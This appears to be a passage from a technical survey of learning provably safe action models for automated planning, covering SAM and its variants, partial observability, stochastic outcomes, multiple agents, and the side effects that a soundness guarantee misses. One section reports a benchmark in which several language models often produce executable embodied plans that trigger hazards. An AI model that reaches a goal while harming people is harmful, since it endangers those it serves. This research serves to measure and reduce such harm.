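Given one drive on petrol alone and another on battery alone, SAM learns a model that permits driving with neither. Juba and colleagues describe how to prevent this by learning preconditions in k-CNF, which is a list of clauses that must all hold. Each clause has at most k literals and holds if any of them is true. For example, "petrol or battery charged" is a clause with two literals.

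The learner starts with every possible clause and deletes those that are false in some recorded pre-state, which is Valiant's elimination algorithm with clauses in place of literals. The drive on petrol with a flat battery deletes "no petrol or battery charged", among others. The drive on battery with an empty tank deletes "petrol or battery flat". Two clauses of length two survive:

- petrol or battery charged
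- no petrol or battery flat

The model now correctly forbids driving with neither energy source. It also forbids driving with both until a trace contains an example. The safety proof for effects still holds because the starting clauses include the single literals.

Longer clauses quickly become numerous. Ten fluents have 20 literals. They form 45 pairs of fluents with four combinations of true and false each, or 180 clauses, and 120 triples with eight combinations each, or 960 clauses. (These counts leave out trivial clauses such as "petrol or no petrol".) If N clauses are possible, at most 2^N sets of them can survive, and the argument behind the base trace bound gives

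m ≥ (1/ε) · (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))

For one action and ε = δ = 0.05, the requirements are:

| Maximum clause length k | Clauses to check per transition | Traces that are enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 | 338 |
| 2 | 200 | 2,833 |
| 3 | 1,160 | 16,141 |

Going from k = 1 to k = 3 multiplies the checking by 58 and the traces by about 48. Lifted actions can need much less of both, because only parameter-bound literals are considered. For example, the action load(p, t, x) has three fluents that fit its parameters, which makes 26 clauses for k = 3.

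### Choosing the bounds

Setting k or n too low can make the learned model unsafe, because the learner's candidate models then exclude the true one. Suppose the truck can run on petrol, a battery or an overhead wire, and the traces include a drive powered by each alone. With k = 2, the learner deletes "petrol or battery charged" because of the drive on the wire, and the other two drives lead it to delete the clauses that pair the wire with petrol or the battery. The model then permits a drive with no source of energy.

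The four drives with the solar panel would have gone exactly as recorded even if charging required both sunshine and an open panel. In that case, a learner of conditional effects with n = 1 would conclude that an open panel is enough, so its model would permit driving under clouds with a flat battery and wrongly predict that the battery will charge. With n = 2, "sunny and panel open" would still be a candidate condition for charging after the four drives, so the model would forbid that cloudy drive.

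Setting the bounds too high never makes the model unsafe, because the longer list includes all the shorter candidates. However, learning takes more time and data, and fewer problems can be solved with the learned model. In the extreme case, where k equals the number of fluents, each of the longest clauses rules out a single state, so the model permits an action only in states that appear in the traces.

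Traces can't show that k is too low, because any successful trace is consistent with too few preconditions. They can sometimes show that n is too low. If a literal became true but all its candidate conditions have been ruled out, then either n is too small or the literal has more than one condition. Conditional-SAM's published pseudocode skips such a literal and so treats it as never changing. An implementation should stop and report an error instead.

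### Splitting actions to remove the conditions

Another option is to replace an action that has a conditional effect with several ordinary actions. An engineer who knows that only the panel matters can rename each recorded drive as "drive with panel open" or "drive with panel closed" and then run SAM. The result is safe if the engineer is right. If sunshine matters too, some drives with the panel open will charge the battery and others won't. SAM will then learn an effect that is missing from some recorded post-states, which is a sign that the engineer's assumption is false.

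The number of versions doubles with each independent condition. A lift with ten passengers would need 1,024 versions of "stop", one for each combination of passengers who might get off. Helper actions can avoid the doubling, but they make plans longer, according to a result by Nebel (2000) that Mordoch and colleagues cite in an earlier version of their paper. Mordoch and colleagues also note that the learner doesn't control how the domain is written. A log that records only "drive" doesn't show which version took place, and an engineer can't split the action without knowing the condition, which the learner is supposed to find.

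### Learning without a preset bound

Jewett and colleagues' method, OHCAM, removes the need to choose n. For each possible effect, it starts with the simplest conditions, such as "never" and "always", and adds literals only when simpler conditions don't fit the data. Each hypothesis loses points for wrong predictions and for extra literals. The agent chooses its own experiments, favouring actions for which the leading hypotheses predict different outcomes.

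This search is far smaller than Conditional-SAM's, which generated 637,000 hypotheses for Nurikabe with n = 3. After training on 100 actions, OHCAM's models solved 70% of test problems in CityCar and at least 96% in each of the other five domains. With the same number of actions, mostly from expert demonstrations, Conditional-SAM's models solved 10% in CityCar, none in Nurikabe, and between 60% and 100% in the rest.

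Jewett and colleagues prove that the search finds a highest-scoring hypothesis for the data, and that without noise the hypothesis's condition is no longer than the true one. They do not prove that the model is safe. After the first two solar-panel drives, "sunny" and "panel open" have the same score. OHCAM would return one of them, while Conditional-SAM forbids the drives where only one of them is true. OHCAM would then choose those drives to find out which condition is correct, so it suits a robot whose mistakes are acceptable while it learns.

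## Learning from incomplete observations, random outcomes and several agents

The learners described so far need complete and accurate records of a single agent whose actions always have the same result. In practice, logs have gaps and errors, actions sometimes fail, and several agents may act between consecutive log entries. Each of these problems invalidates a different step in SAM's reasoning and needs its own fix.

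### When the log leaves out a fact

Suppose again that driving shuts the truck's door. One recorded drive starts with the door open, and the log doesn't record the door's position afterwards. SAM's deletion rule would correctly drop "door shut" from the preconditions, because the drive worked with the door open. But SAM would not learn that driving shuts the door, because the log doesn't show the change. The learned model would allow a drive with the door open and predict that the door is still open on arrival, so a plan that then loads the truck without opening the door would fail.

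With complete records, missing an effect does no harm because the learner still keeps the same literal as a precondition. The gap removes this protection because the learner can delete the precondition based on the state before the drive, but lacks the evidence to learn the effect.

Le, Juba and Stern (2024), in *Learning Safe Action Models with Partial Observability*, solved this with an algorithm called PI-SAM (Partial Information SAM). It applies SAM's rules to a literal only if the log gives the literal's value both before and after the action. At the start, "door open" and "door shut" are both preconditions of driving, so the model forbids it. A recorded drive then has one of these results:

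| Door before | Door after | What PI-SAM does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Not recorded | Nothing |
| Not recorded | Shut | Nothing |
| Shut | Shut | Deletes the precondition "door open" |
| Open | Shut | Deletes the precondition "door shut" and adds it as an effect |

The drive in the example is the first case, so the model still does not allow driving until another transition records the door's state both before and after. PI-SAM can still use the example transition to learn about any other fact that the log records both before and after it.

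"Safe" means the same here as it does for SAM, whichever values are missing. The guarantee requires the recorded values to be correct and the log to mark missing values as missing. The planner still needs to know the whole starting state.

### What the gaps cost

If the log never records a fluent's value, no provably safe model can permit any action, because each action might need the fluent to be true or false and the log can't rule out either. An engineer can delete the fluent from the domain, but that assumes it never matters.

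Le and colleagues therefore need an assumption about the gaps to prove approximate completeness. They call it bounded concealment. Whenever someone takes an action while a literal that it doesn't need is false, the log must give that fluent's value both before and after with a probability of at least η. The number of traces that is enough is then

m ≥ (1/(εη)) · (2 ln 3 · |A| · |F| + ln(1/δ))

where |A| is the number of actions and |F| the number of fluents. This is SAM's bound divided by η. If the log records each value independently with probability v, then η = v². For the lifted truck domain, which needs 412 traces with complete records, the bound rises to 1,646 traces if the log has half the values and about 41,000 if it has a tenth.

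Tests on five domains closely match this scaling. Le and colleagues counted the transitions needed to learn all the preconditions correctly:

| Domain | All values recorded | 30% recorded | 10% recorded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanoi | 1 | 10 | 95 |
| N-puzzle | 1 | 9 | 92 |
| Ferry | 4 | 42 | 355 |
| Gripper | 5 | 51 | 476 |
| Sokoban | 6 | 55 | 563 |

The formula predicts increases by factors of about 11 and 100, and the measured factors are 9 to 10.5 and 89 to 95. (The paper calls 0.3 and 0.1 "masking" probabilities, but the results make sense only if they are the chances that the log records a value.)

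PI-SAM learns more easily when observations are missing at random. If a log instead mentions the door only when it is open, and driving always shuts the door, the log never records the door's position both before and after a drive. η is then zero, and PI-SAM never learns the drive action. An engineer who knows this convention can fix the problem by filling in "shut" wherever the log omits the door's position.

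The same difficulty can arise when a camera loses sight of the object the agent is handling. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) tests a learner called NeSyAM on images in which the regions relevant to the action are covered. The test checks whether the most probable role for each fact is correct. Such a learner can produce a usable model where PI-SAM would not, but the most probable role has not been proven correct.

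### Combining evidence from several transitions

PI-SAM ignores some conclusive evidence. Suppose the log contains three refuelling stops, and each gives the door's position only once:

- The door was open before the first stop, so refuelling doesn't need a shut door.
- The door was open after the second stop, so refuelling doesn't shut it.
- The door was shut after the third stop, so refuelling doesn't open it.

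Together these show that the truck can refuel with its door open and that the door will stay open. Le and colleagues' second algorithm, EPI-SAM (Extended PI-SAM), can infer this, but PI-SAM can't because no single transition gives the door's position both before and after the action.

EPI-SAM also handles gaps of several steps. Suppose the door is open, the truck drives and then goes through a wash, and the door is shut afterwards, with no record of its position in between. EPI-SAM adds the clause "driving shuts the door or washing shuts the door", much as Extended SAM does when an effect could belong to either of two parameters. It also adds that washing doesn't open the door, and that if driving opens it, washing must shut it.

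EPI-SAM rules out preconditions by contradiction. It assumes that a literal held before every use of an action, and deletes the literal from the action's preconditions if no set of effects could then explain the log. Suppose the door was open before a refuelling stop, the truck drove off straight afterwards, and the log doesn't record the door's position in between. If driving needed a shut door, refuelling must have shut it. But the three stops above show that refuelling never moves the door, so EPI-SAM deletes "door shut" from the preconditions of driving.

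*Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (Amir and Chang, 2008) introduced SLAF, an algorithm that maintains a formula describing all the transition rules and current states that fit a partly observed history. The more recent EPI-SAM keeps a similar record of possible effects, but uses it to look for plans that work under all of them.

#### Conformant planning

An ordinary planner can't handle a clause such as "driving or washing shuts the door". EPI-SAM therefore produces a problem for a conformant planner, which searches for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal in every situation it treats as possible. The agent observes nothing while carrying out the plan.

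EPI-SAM encodes uncertainty about actions' effects in the initial state. For each action and literal, it adds a hidden fluent that is true if the literal is an effect of the action. The clauses restrict the possible combinations of hidden fluents, and each action has the effects whose hidden fluents are true.

Suppose the goal is a shut door, and other transitions have shown that driving and washing work whether the door is open or shut. Driving and then washing is a conformant plan, because the door ends up shut under every combination that fits the log. Driving alone is not, because washing may be the action that shuts the door. If the agent can check the door partway through, a contingent planner can produce a branching plan from the same problem, which may let the agent skip the wash.

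Learning takes polynomial time, at most about |A| times as long as PI-SAM. Planning can be much slower, because the planner has to allow for every combination of unsettled effects.

#### How strong EPI-SAM is

Le and colleagues prove that EPI-SAM keeps a precondition only if some model consistent with the traces requires it, and that any plan it rejects because of uncertain effects fails under some such model. They conclude that EPI-SAM gives the strongest safe action model. As before, this holds only if "safe" means provably safe given the traces.

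Their broader claim, that no safe algorithm can solve a problem that EPI-SAM can't, is false. Suppose the only trace records a complete starting state, a drive, a wash and a complete final state, but not the door's position in between. The trace doesn't show whether washing needs the door open or shut, so EPI-SAM requires both and never permits washing. Yet an agent in the same starting state can safely repeat the two actions, because they are certain to produce the same final state. The theorem applies to models that give each action a fixed list of preconditions, and such a model can't represent the fact that washing works after this particular drive.

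#### Tests against FAMA

Le and colleagues compared their algorithms with FAMA on ten competition domains. They measured precision, the share of transitions permitted by the learned preconditions that are possible in the true model, and recall, the share of possible transitions that the learned preconditions permit. Averaged over the ten domains, the results for preconditions are:

| Values recorded | Measure | FAMA | PI-SAM | EPI-SAM* |
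| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | Precision | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30% | Recall | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 10% | Precision | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10% | Recall | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

PI-SAM's proof guarantees perfect precision, so its recall is more informative. The recall shows that PI-SAM permitted about as many of the possible transitions as FAMA did.

EPI-SAM*, a simplified version, outputs an ordinary action model and leaves out unsettled effects, which makes it unsafe. Le and colleagues did not test the full EPI-SAM, so they have no evidence on how well conformant planners handle its output. They also did not measure how many problems a planner could solve with any of the models. The test set had only three traces per domain. The recall figures are also hard to reconcile with the transition counts above. In Gripper with 10% of values recorded, PI-SAM reached full recall after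 ten traces of about 20 steps each, or about 200 transitions, but it needed 476 in the other experiment.

### When the log is wrong

PI-SAM can handle missing values but, like SAM, not wrong ones. One repair is to delete a literal from an action's preconditions only after it has read false several times. In the earlier example, where a sensor is wrong 1% of the time and the log contains 100 uses of an action, a true precondition should read false about once. If the learner requires at least six false readings instead of one, the chance of losing a particular true precondition falls from 63% to about one in 1,900.

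The chance never reaches zero, because six misreadings of a true precondition are always possible. The safety guarantee is therefore probabilistic. It holds for most noisy logs but fails for a few, whereas SAM's guarantee holds for every accurate log. The threshold also makes the model stricter, because an irrelevant literal that is false in only 3% of uses will usually remain a precondition.

A threshold needs some knowledge of the error rate. If each fluent has its own unknown error rate and the world itself is random, safe learning is impossible. To see why, suppose the log shows the door open before 90% of loads and shut before the other 10%, with no pattern. At least two worlds could produce this log:

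- Loading needs an open door. The door was open every time, and its sensor is wrong 10% of the time.
- Loading works with the door in either position. The sensor is perfect, and the wind had blown the door shut before 10% of loads.

More traces won't help a learner tell these worlds apart, because both produce the same readings at the same rates. Dropping the precondition "door open" is unsafe in the world with the faulty sensor, but keeping it wrongly forbids a tenth of the loads in the windy world. As with numeric preconditions, "impossible" means that no learner can be both safe and approximately complete.

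The randomness matters because it can hide a faulty sensor. If a door moved only when someone moved it, the learner could detect the fault, because the sensor's readings would change during actions that don't affect the door. A shared error rate across fluents also helps, because the learner can estimate it from a fluent that never changes.

If a sensor can flag doubtful readings, an engineer can mark those values as missing and use PI-SAM. This keeps the full guarantee as long as the remaining readings are correct.

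### When outcomes are random

Suppose the truck's engine starts on only nine attempts out of ten. After one failed attempt, SAM's rules wrongly imply that the start action doesn't turn the engine on. An effect that has never occurred may also still occur next time, so no log, however long, is enough to prove exactly what an action will do.

The rule for deleting preconditions survives, because an action's preconditions must hold every time someone takes it. Juba and Stern (2022), in *Learning Probably Approximately Complete and Safe Action Models for Stochastic Worlds*, keep this rule and replace fixed effects with ranges of probability. Their algorithm, SAM+, takes each literal and counts the n recorded uses of the action in which the literal was false beforehand. If it became true in k of them, the range is:

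| What the log shows | Range for the effect's probability |
| --- | --- |
| It sometimes became true | k/n ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) |
| It always became true | 1 − ln(1/δ)/n to 1 |
| It never became true | 0 to ln(1/δ)/n |

Here δ is the chance that a range misses the true probability, and SAM+ limits every range to values between 0 and 1. The condition the paper prints for "always" is based on uses in which the literal was already true, so it would classify an engine that starts half the time as almost certain to start. The proof repeats this condition, but its probability calculation justifies the range only for the condition in the table.

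SAM+ outputs the ranges in an extension of PPDDL, the probabilistic version of PDDL. A planner then looks for the policy (a rule that chooses an action for each state) whose worst-case probability of success within these ranges is highest.

#### A small example

Suppose the engine started in 90 of 100 recorded attempts. With δ = 0.05, the range is 0.9 ± 0.136, or 0.764 to 1 after the cut-off. A policy that tries once has a worst-case success rate of 76%. One that tries up to three times has a worst-case rate of 98.7%, since it fails only if all three attempts fail.

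These figures give 95% confidence in a single range. To be 95% confident in every range at once, the learner has to divide δ by the number of ranges. With seven fluents and 12 actions there are 168 ranges, and dividing δ by 168 widens the margin for the engine from 0.136 to 0.21.

Effects that never appear in the log can matter more in long plans. If the log has 100 drives without a puncture, the chance of a puncture on each drive could still be 3%. The worst-case chance of completing 50 drives without a puncture is 22%. With 10,000 puncture-free drives in the log, it would be 98.5%. When outcomes are random, every step adds some uncertainty, whereas a safe deterministic model has no error to accumulate.

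#### What the guarantee becomes

Juba and Stern prove that every action the model permits is applicable and that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the ranges contain the true probabilities. The planner's worst-case success rate is then a lower bound on the policy's actual success rate. A safe model can still produce a policy with a 60% chance of success, as long as the worst-case rate calculated from the model is no higher than 60%.

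Completeness is relative to whoever produced the traces. If their policies reach the goal with probability p, then with enough traces the learned model yields policies that succeed with probability at least p − ε. The average is over new problems as well as random outcomes. The traces may include attempts that never reached the goal, and a learner given mediocre demonstrations is guaranteed only mediocre results. The number of traces that is enough, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, is

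m ≥ (4096 · |A|² · |F|³ · L²) / ((1 − ε)⁴ · ε⁴) · ln(4|F||A|/δ)

where L is the average number of steps. For 12 actions, seven fluents, four steps and ε = δ = 0.05, this comes to about 5.6 quadrillion traces. The formula is polynomial, but nobody could use it to plan data collection. The example with the engine suggests that far less data can be useful, though Juba and Stern report no experiments.

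They also describe a version for ordinary PPDDL planners, which need a single probability for each effect. It uses the midpoint of each range and adds preconditions that block actions with too little data. The guarantee falls to p − 3ε, and the model can make impossible outcomes look possible. For example, in their companion note, *An Example of the SAM+ Algorithm for Learning Action Models* (2022), an agent fetches coffee for a user, and the converted model includes a 1% chance that the user gets a coffee when the agent merely leaves the office without an umbrella.

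The coffee example also contradicts one of their theorems, which states that the model overestimates a plan's success probability by a factor of at most 1 + ε. If the true probability is zero, no such factor exists. A limit of ε on the difference between the two probabilities would avoid the problem, and their completeness proof needs only that limit.

#### Effects that occur together

SAM+ assumes that an action's effects occur independently of each other. Loading a package onto a truck breaks this assumption, because a successful load both puts the package on the truck and removes it from its previous location. If loads succeed 90% of the time, a model with independent effects gives a 9% chance that the package is in both places and a 9% chance that it is in neither. Using a single variable for the package's location avoids this problem, and Juba and Stern say their method extends to variables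 with several values.

Deng and Juba (2026), in *Stochastic Safe Action Model Learning*, drop the independence assumption for actions that have only a few possible sets of effects. Loading has two such sets, since either both changes happen or neither does. Their method takes polynomial time and a polynomial number of traces if the number of sets per action is bounded by a constant. It permits an action only in states where its model of the outcomes is accurate, and it guarantees approximate completeness. Deng and Juba say that this covers many benchmark domains that the independence assumption excludes.

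### When several agents act at once

With several agents, SAM can't always tell whose action caused a change. Mordoch and colleagues illustrate this with an online shop. In one step, a customer buys an item, a second customer rates a different item, and a third browses the item the first is buying. That item is then marked as browsed. The rating can't have caused this, because it didn't involve that item, but the buying or the browsing could have.

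MA-SAM (Multi-Agent SAM) records the clause "buying or browsing marks the item as browsed". If, in another transition, someone buys an item that is not marked as browsed before or after the purchase, buying can't be the cause, so browsing must be. MA-SAM applies SAM's rules for excluding preconditions and effects to every action in the step that involves the relevant objects.

This works only if the agents don't interfere with each other. Acting together must produce just the sum of their separate effects, and no agent's effects may contradict another's effects or preconditions. The method therefore doesn't cover two robots that together lift a crate too heavy for either one. Mordoch and colleagues prove that the learned model is safe in the full sense when these conditions hold.

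#### When more data makes the model stricter

With SAM, extra traces can only make a model more permissive, but MA-SAM can lose actions as data are added. It keeps an action with an unsettled effect if the same literal is still a precondition, because the effect would then change nothing. If a new transition rules out that precondition, MA-SAM drops the action. In tests on Blocks and Logistics, the share of problems solved with MA-SAM's models fell to zero at 50 and 55 transitions respectively, and Mordoch and colleagues give dropped actions as one reason for such falls. Keeping the literal as a precondition until the effect is settled would be safe and avoid this loss.

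If two actions always occur together, the learner cannot tell which one causes a change, however many traces it has, and MA-SAM may never permit either. Treating every combination of actions as one action and running SAM avoids this ambiguity, but five agents with four actions each have 3,124 combinations, and SAM has to observe each one before a plan can use it. A second algorithm, MA-SAM+, learns combinations only where the separate effects are unclear. In the shop, it could add the macro-action "buy and browse the same item", which certainly marks the item as browsed. The running time of MA-SAM+ can grow exponentially with the number of agents.

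#### A limit for every safe learner

The number of traces can grow in the same way. For k agents with N_A actions each, N_F fluents and at most κ agents acting at once, Mordoch and colleagues prove that in the worst case any safe learner needs a number of traces of at least the order of

(1/ε) · (N_F · N_A^κ · C(k, κ) + ln(1/δ))

where C(k, κ) is the number of ways to choose κ agents from k. With five agents, four actions each and 50 fluents, the first term in the brackets is 1,000 if the agents take turns and 32,000 if three act at once.

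For a single agent, the limit matches SAM's trace bound up to a constant factor, so no safe learner can guarantee approximate completeness across all domains with substantially fewer traces. Far fewer may be enough for particular domains.

#### What the tests found

Mordoch and colleagues tested both algorithms on seven benchmark domains and a new one based on the cooking game *Overcooked*. For comparison, they ran SAM on only the transitions in which a single agent acted. With SAM's models, the planner solved no test problems in Blocks, Satellite or Sokoban, but it solved many with the models from MA-SAM and MA-SAM+. Macro-actions made the most difference when there was little data. After ten transitions in Depots, the planner solved 73% of problems with MA-SAM+'s model and none with MA-SAM's. In Rovers, it solved fewer than 40% with either algorithm's model, even with up to 1,000 transitions.

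The set-up exaggerates the advantage over SAM. In the original traces, only one agent acted in 76% to 98% of transitions, depending on the domain. The researchers therefore inserted dummy actions that switch a dummy fluent on or off. This reduced the share to between 10% and 34% and left SAM with little data. They also added the dummy fluent to some of the goals, so solving those problems required learning from joint actions.

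A separate test on Rovers, without dummy actions, better shows how the algorithms perform on ordinary traces. All three performed similarly with two and eight agents, and the new ones had an advantage mostly with four. With 16 agents, none of the learned models solved any test problems.

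## Checking what the guarantee leaves out

A hospital uses a robot to carry medicine from the pharmacy fridge to patients' rooms. Nurses drove it by remote control for a month, and SAM learned an action model from the logs. A nurse now enters the goal "insulin in room 4", and the planner returns three steps: take the insulin from the fridge, drive to room 4, and unload.

If SAM's assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the robot can execute all three steps, that every fluent in the model will take its predicted value, and that the insulin will end up in room 4. Some of the things that can still go wrong are outside the theorem's scope. Others violate one of its assumptions, in which case a certified plan can fail.

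### Harm in a fact that the model omits

Taking the insulin leaves the fridge door open, and the rest of the stock gets warm. The log has no fluent for the door, so the door can't appear in the model or the goal. The plan still runs exactly as predicted, so the theorem holds, but it does not cover the damage to the stock.

Such a change is called a side effect. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define it as any change in the real world that the plan causes and that is not part of the goal. A definition based on the model would miss the open door, because the model does not represent it. Klassen and colleagues argue that learned models make unwanted side effects more likely. People who write a model by hand usually develop the goal along with it, and have to think about the part of the world they are describing, whereas someone who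 enters a goal into a learned model may not know which fluents it has.

### When the omitted fact decides whether an action works

An omitted fluent does double damage if an action depends on it. It hides side effects, and it also makes the guarantee false.

Suppose each drive drains the robot's battery, the robot can't drive on a flat battery, and every stop has a charger. The log records only the robot's location. Three transitions are enough to defeat SAM:

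| Action | Recorded before | Recorded after | Battery (not recorded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| drive(pharmacy, room 4) | at pharmacy | at room 4 | full → flat |
| recharge(room 4) | at room 4 | at room 4 | flat → full |
| drive(room 4, pharmacy) | at room 4 | at pharmacy | full → flat |

For drive(x, y), SAM learns the preconditions "at x" and "not at y" and the effects "at y" and "not at x". For recharge(x), it learns the precondition "at x" and no effects. Now the robot has to go to room 4 again. The model permits drive(pharmacy, room 4), so the planner returns that single step, and the robot doesn't move. A search for the shortest plan will never include a recharge, because recharging has no effect in the model.

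The failed drive starts from the same recorded state as the first transition, so even a learner that memorised the log would permit it. SAM's generalisation from one drive to others therefore did not cause the failure. More traces from the same nurses won't help, because they always recharged before driving and so no entry in the log contradicts the model.

If the log records the battery's state, the same three transitions are enough to learn the correct model. Both drives started with a full battery and ended with a flat one, so SAM keeps "battery full" as a precondition and adds "battery flat" as an effect. It also learns that recharging fills the battery, and the planner then starts by recharging.

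In general, leaving out a fluent is certain to preserve soundness only if the fluent never affects whether an action works or what happens to the recorded fluents. The fridge door meets this condition, but the battery doesn't.

The failure can itself cause harm, depending on where the robot stops. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (2019) treats having to replan in a state that people consider risky as a side effect of planning with a simplified model. Running out of power in front of a fire door would be an example. The paper finds that improving the model in the states that lead to a risky state is more useful than improving it in the risky state itself. Here, that means tracking the battery before the robot enters the corridor.

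### A goal that is wrong or incomplete

Suppose the hospital adds a sensor to the fridge door. SAM now learns that taking medicine opens the door, and the model correctly predicts that the door will still be open when the plan ends. (Driving has no parameter for a fridge, so SAM does not make a shut fridge a precondition for it.) The planner returns the same three steps, because the goal covers only the insulin and shutting the door would make the plan longer.

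Classical planning accepts any final state that contains the goal's literals, as *Goal Alignment* (2023) explains. If there are 20 fluents and the goal fixes one of them, 524,288 combinations of values count as success. The theorem guarantees that the plan ends in one of these states, but not that anybody would want that state. It also doesn't guarantee that the goal is correct. If the goal is to take insulin to room 4 but the patient moved to room 6 this morning, the plan takes the insulin to whoever is now in room 4.

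Klassen and colleagues list six ways in which people come to enter a bad goal:

- They don't foresee the side effect.
- They misunderstand what a fluent stands for.
- They don't know that the model has a fluent for the side effect.
- The model has no such fluent.
- The model wrongly shows the side effect as impossible, and they rely on that.
- They expect the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense.

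A safe model prevents only wrong predictions about the fluents it includes. People can easily misunderstand what a fluent records without noticing. For example, if the log sets "insulin in room 4" to true when the robot's drawer unlocks, the robot's goal counts as reached before anyone has taken the insulin out.

### Counting side effects

The planner can also try to change as little as possible. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, define the disruption of a plan π as the number of fluents that differ between the first state and the last:

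D(π) = |I △ Γ(I, π)|

Here I is the set of fluents true at the start, Γ(I, π) is the set true at the end, and △ selects the fluents in exactly one of the two sets. In their example, a truck can deliver two packages by two equally short plans. One leaves the truck away from its starting point and has a disruption of 6, while the other brings it back and has a disruption of 4. Their planner minimises the cost of the actions plus the disruption times a user-chosen weight. If each action costs 1, any weight above 1 makes the robot shut the fridge.

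Making fewer changes does not always reduce harm. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) compares several measures of side effects. In one test domain, a robot truck leaks oil wherever it goes but can clean up to three cells. A beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The ordinary plan made 17 unnecessary changes to fluents and blocked all three of the animals' possible goals. The plan with the fewest unnecessary changes made 13 but still blocked all three goals. In a problem from the Floortile benchmark, minimising unnecessary changes reduced them from five or six to one or two, but in one version the resulting plan blocked another agent's goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable.

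The researchers then gave the planner a list of the other agents' possible goals and had it block as few as possible. In the oil domain, the resulting plan blocked one goal instead of three, but planning took 38 seconds instead of half a second.

With a safe learned model, this check is reliable when it finds that a nurse can still reach her goal after the robot has finished, but not when it finds that she can't. A conservative model may make a reachable goal look unreachable, and the method requires every listed goal to be reachable at the start. If the hospital drops that goal from the list, the planner may block it without counting it as a side effect.

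Measures that compare only the first and last states also miss temporary harm. A robot that blocks a fire door for ten minutes and then moves away gets no penalty for it.

### An action that works and does harm

A log of successful executions can include dangerous ones, because "successful" means only that the action worked. Suppose the model has a fluent for whether the corridor is clear. If the nurses always waited for a clear corridor, SAM keeps "corridor clear" as a precondition of driving, and the robot will wait too. But if a nurse once squeezed the robot past a patient on crutches, SAM deletes the precondition, and the model permits driving while patients are in the way. The theorem still holds, because the robot can drive down an occupied corridor, but it doesn't rule out hitting a patient.

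A conservative model therefore reflects its operators' caution only by chance, and each extra trace can remove some of that caution. An engineer who finds careless transitions in the log can exclude them before learning, and the model will still be safe.

*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* measured how often executable plans are harmful. Its benchmark, DESPITE, has 12,279 planning tasks, each in two versions. The language model sees one version, which gives the actions' preconditions and effects and some context, such as "a child is near the table". The other version, hidden from the model, adds a danger counter that goes up if, for example, the robot puts a knife on the table while the child is near. A program checks whether the plan reaches the goal and whether the counter is still at zero.

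The researchers tested 23 language models on 1,044 of the harder tasks. Four of the five best planners had these results:

| Language model | Plans that reach the goal | Share of those that trigger no danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 99.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 99.5% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Thinking | 99.3% | 56.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 48.2% |

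The researchers picked tasks that a panel of seven language models had found difficult, so these rates are not typical of everyday tasks. They also accessed the proprietary models in November 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the gap would exist even for a classical planner with a perfect action model. It would reach the goal every time, but nothing would make it avoid a danger that isn't covered by its goal. In a typical DESPITE task, the safe reference plan is one step longer than the dangerous one, so a search for the shortest plan would tend to return a dangerous plan.

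### What constraints repair

PDDL3, a later version of the planning language, lets users state what must not happen at any point in a plan. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example that no block may ever be on top of a fragile block. They call a plan safe if it satisfies every constraint, and they require a plan to be safe and reach the goal. To train language models to plan this way, they built a set of example plans and kept only those that the plan checker VAL accepted. In *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions*, Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) study a simpler constraint, a formula that must stay false throughout the plan. The hospital could use "the fridge is open and the robot is away from the pharmacy", which would force the robot to shut the fridge before it leaves.

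If the model is safe, such a check is also valid in the real world. The soundness proof shows by induction that the fluents have the same values in each state of the real execution as in the predicted one, so a constraint on those fluents holds in one exactly when it holds in the other. This isn't guaranteed with an unsafe model. If the model lacked the effect "fridge open", the three-step plan would pass the check and still leave the fridge open.

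The check carries over only for constraints that the model's fluents can express. Until the hospital installs the sensor, no constraint can refer to the fridge door. Privacy breaches, which DESPITE also covers, are even harder to express, because often no sensor can detect them. "Throughout" also means in every state between actions, so if the robot passes the fire door in the middle of a single drive, no state records it there. A ten-minute deadline needs durations, which a classical action model doesn't have.

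Constraints never make a safe model unsafe, because they only rule out plans. But with a conservative model, they may rule out every plan. For example, if the traces never show the robot shutting the fridge, the hospital's constraint blocks every delivery of refrigerated medicine.

### A plan that is longer than necessary

Suppose the nurses used the lift only when the robot's drawer was empty, and took a long ramp when it was full. SAM keeps "drawer empty" as a precondition of taking the lift, so the robot carries the insulin up the ramp, which takes twelve minutes instead of one. The theorem does not cover this delay, even if the patient needs the insulin urgently.

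An optimal planner returns the lowest-cost plan that the model permits. A safe model permits only plans that work, so this plan's cost can't be lower than the true optimum, but it can be higher by any factor.

The trace bounds do imply a modest guarantee about plan quality. With enough traces, the model will usually permit the operator's plan for at least a fraction 1 − ε of new problems from the same source. For those problems, an optimal planner's plan is at least as good as the operator's. So the robot will rarely be slower than the nurses were, but it may never be faster. One demonstration of the lift with a full drawer would remove the restriction.

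### A ward that has changed

Juba and colleagues define the learning problem so that the traces and the new task follow the same true model. Suppose the hospital has since installed a door on the way to room 4 that the robot can't open. If the model has no fluent for the door, the guarantee doesn't hold, and the robot will get stuck. The door is another hidden variable, which had the same value in every trace. But a change in the mix of orders leaves every plan sound and affects only how many orders the planner can handle.

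Fluents that never varied in the traces can protect against such changes. If the traces include "way open from x to y", and this was true before every drive, SAM keeps it as a precondition. Once staff record that the way is blocked, the precondition is false and a plan can't include that drive.

After a known change in how an action works, the hospital should relearn the model using only traces recorded after the change, because a single older transition can remove a precondition that the action now needs.

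### The case for the guarantee

Defenders of the method can reply that its guarantee was only ever that plans would be sound. Juba and colleagues contrast this guarantee, which makes safety a strict requirement, with reinforcement learning research that tries to maximise safety, defined as avoiding undesirable states or being able to return home.

Executability is also necessary for a wider safety case, because checking the predicted course for harm is of little use if the robot may depart from it.

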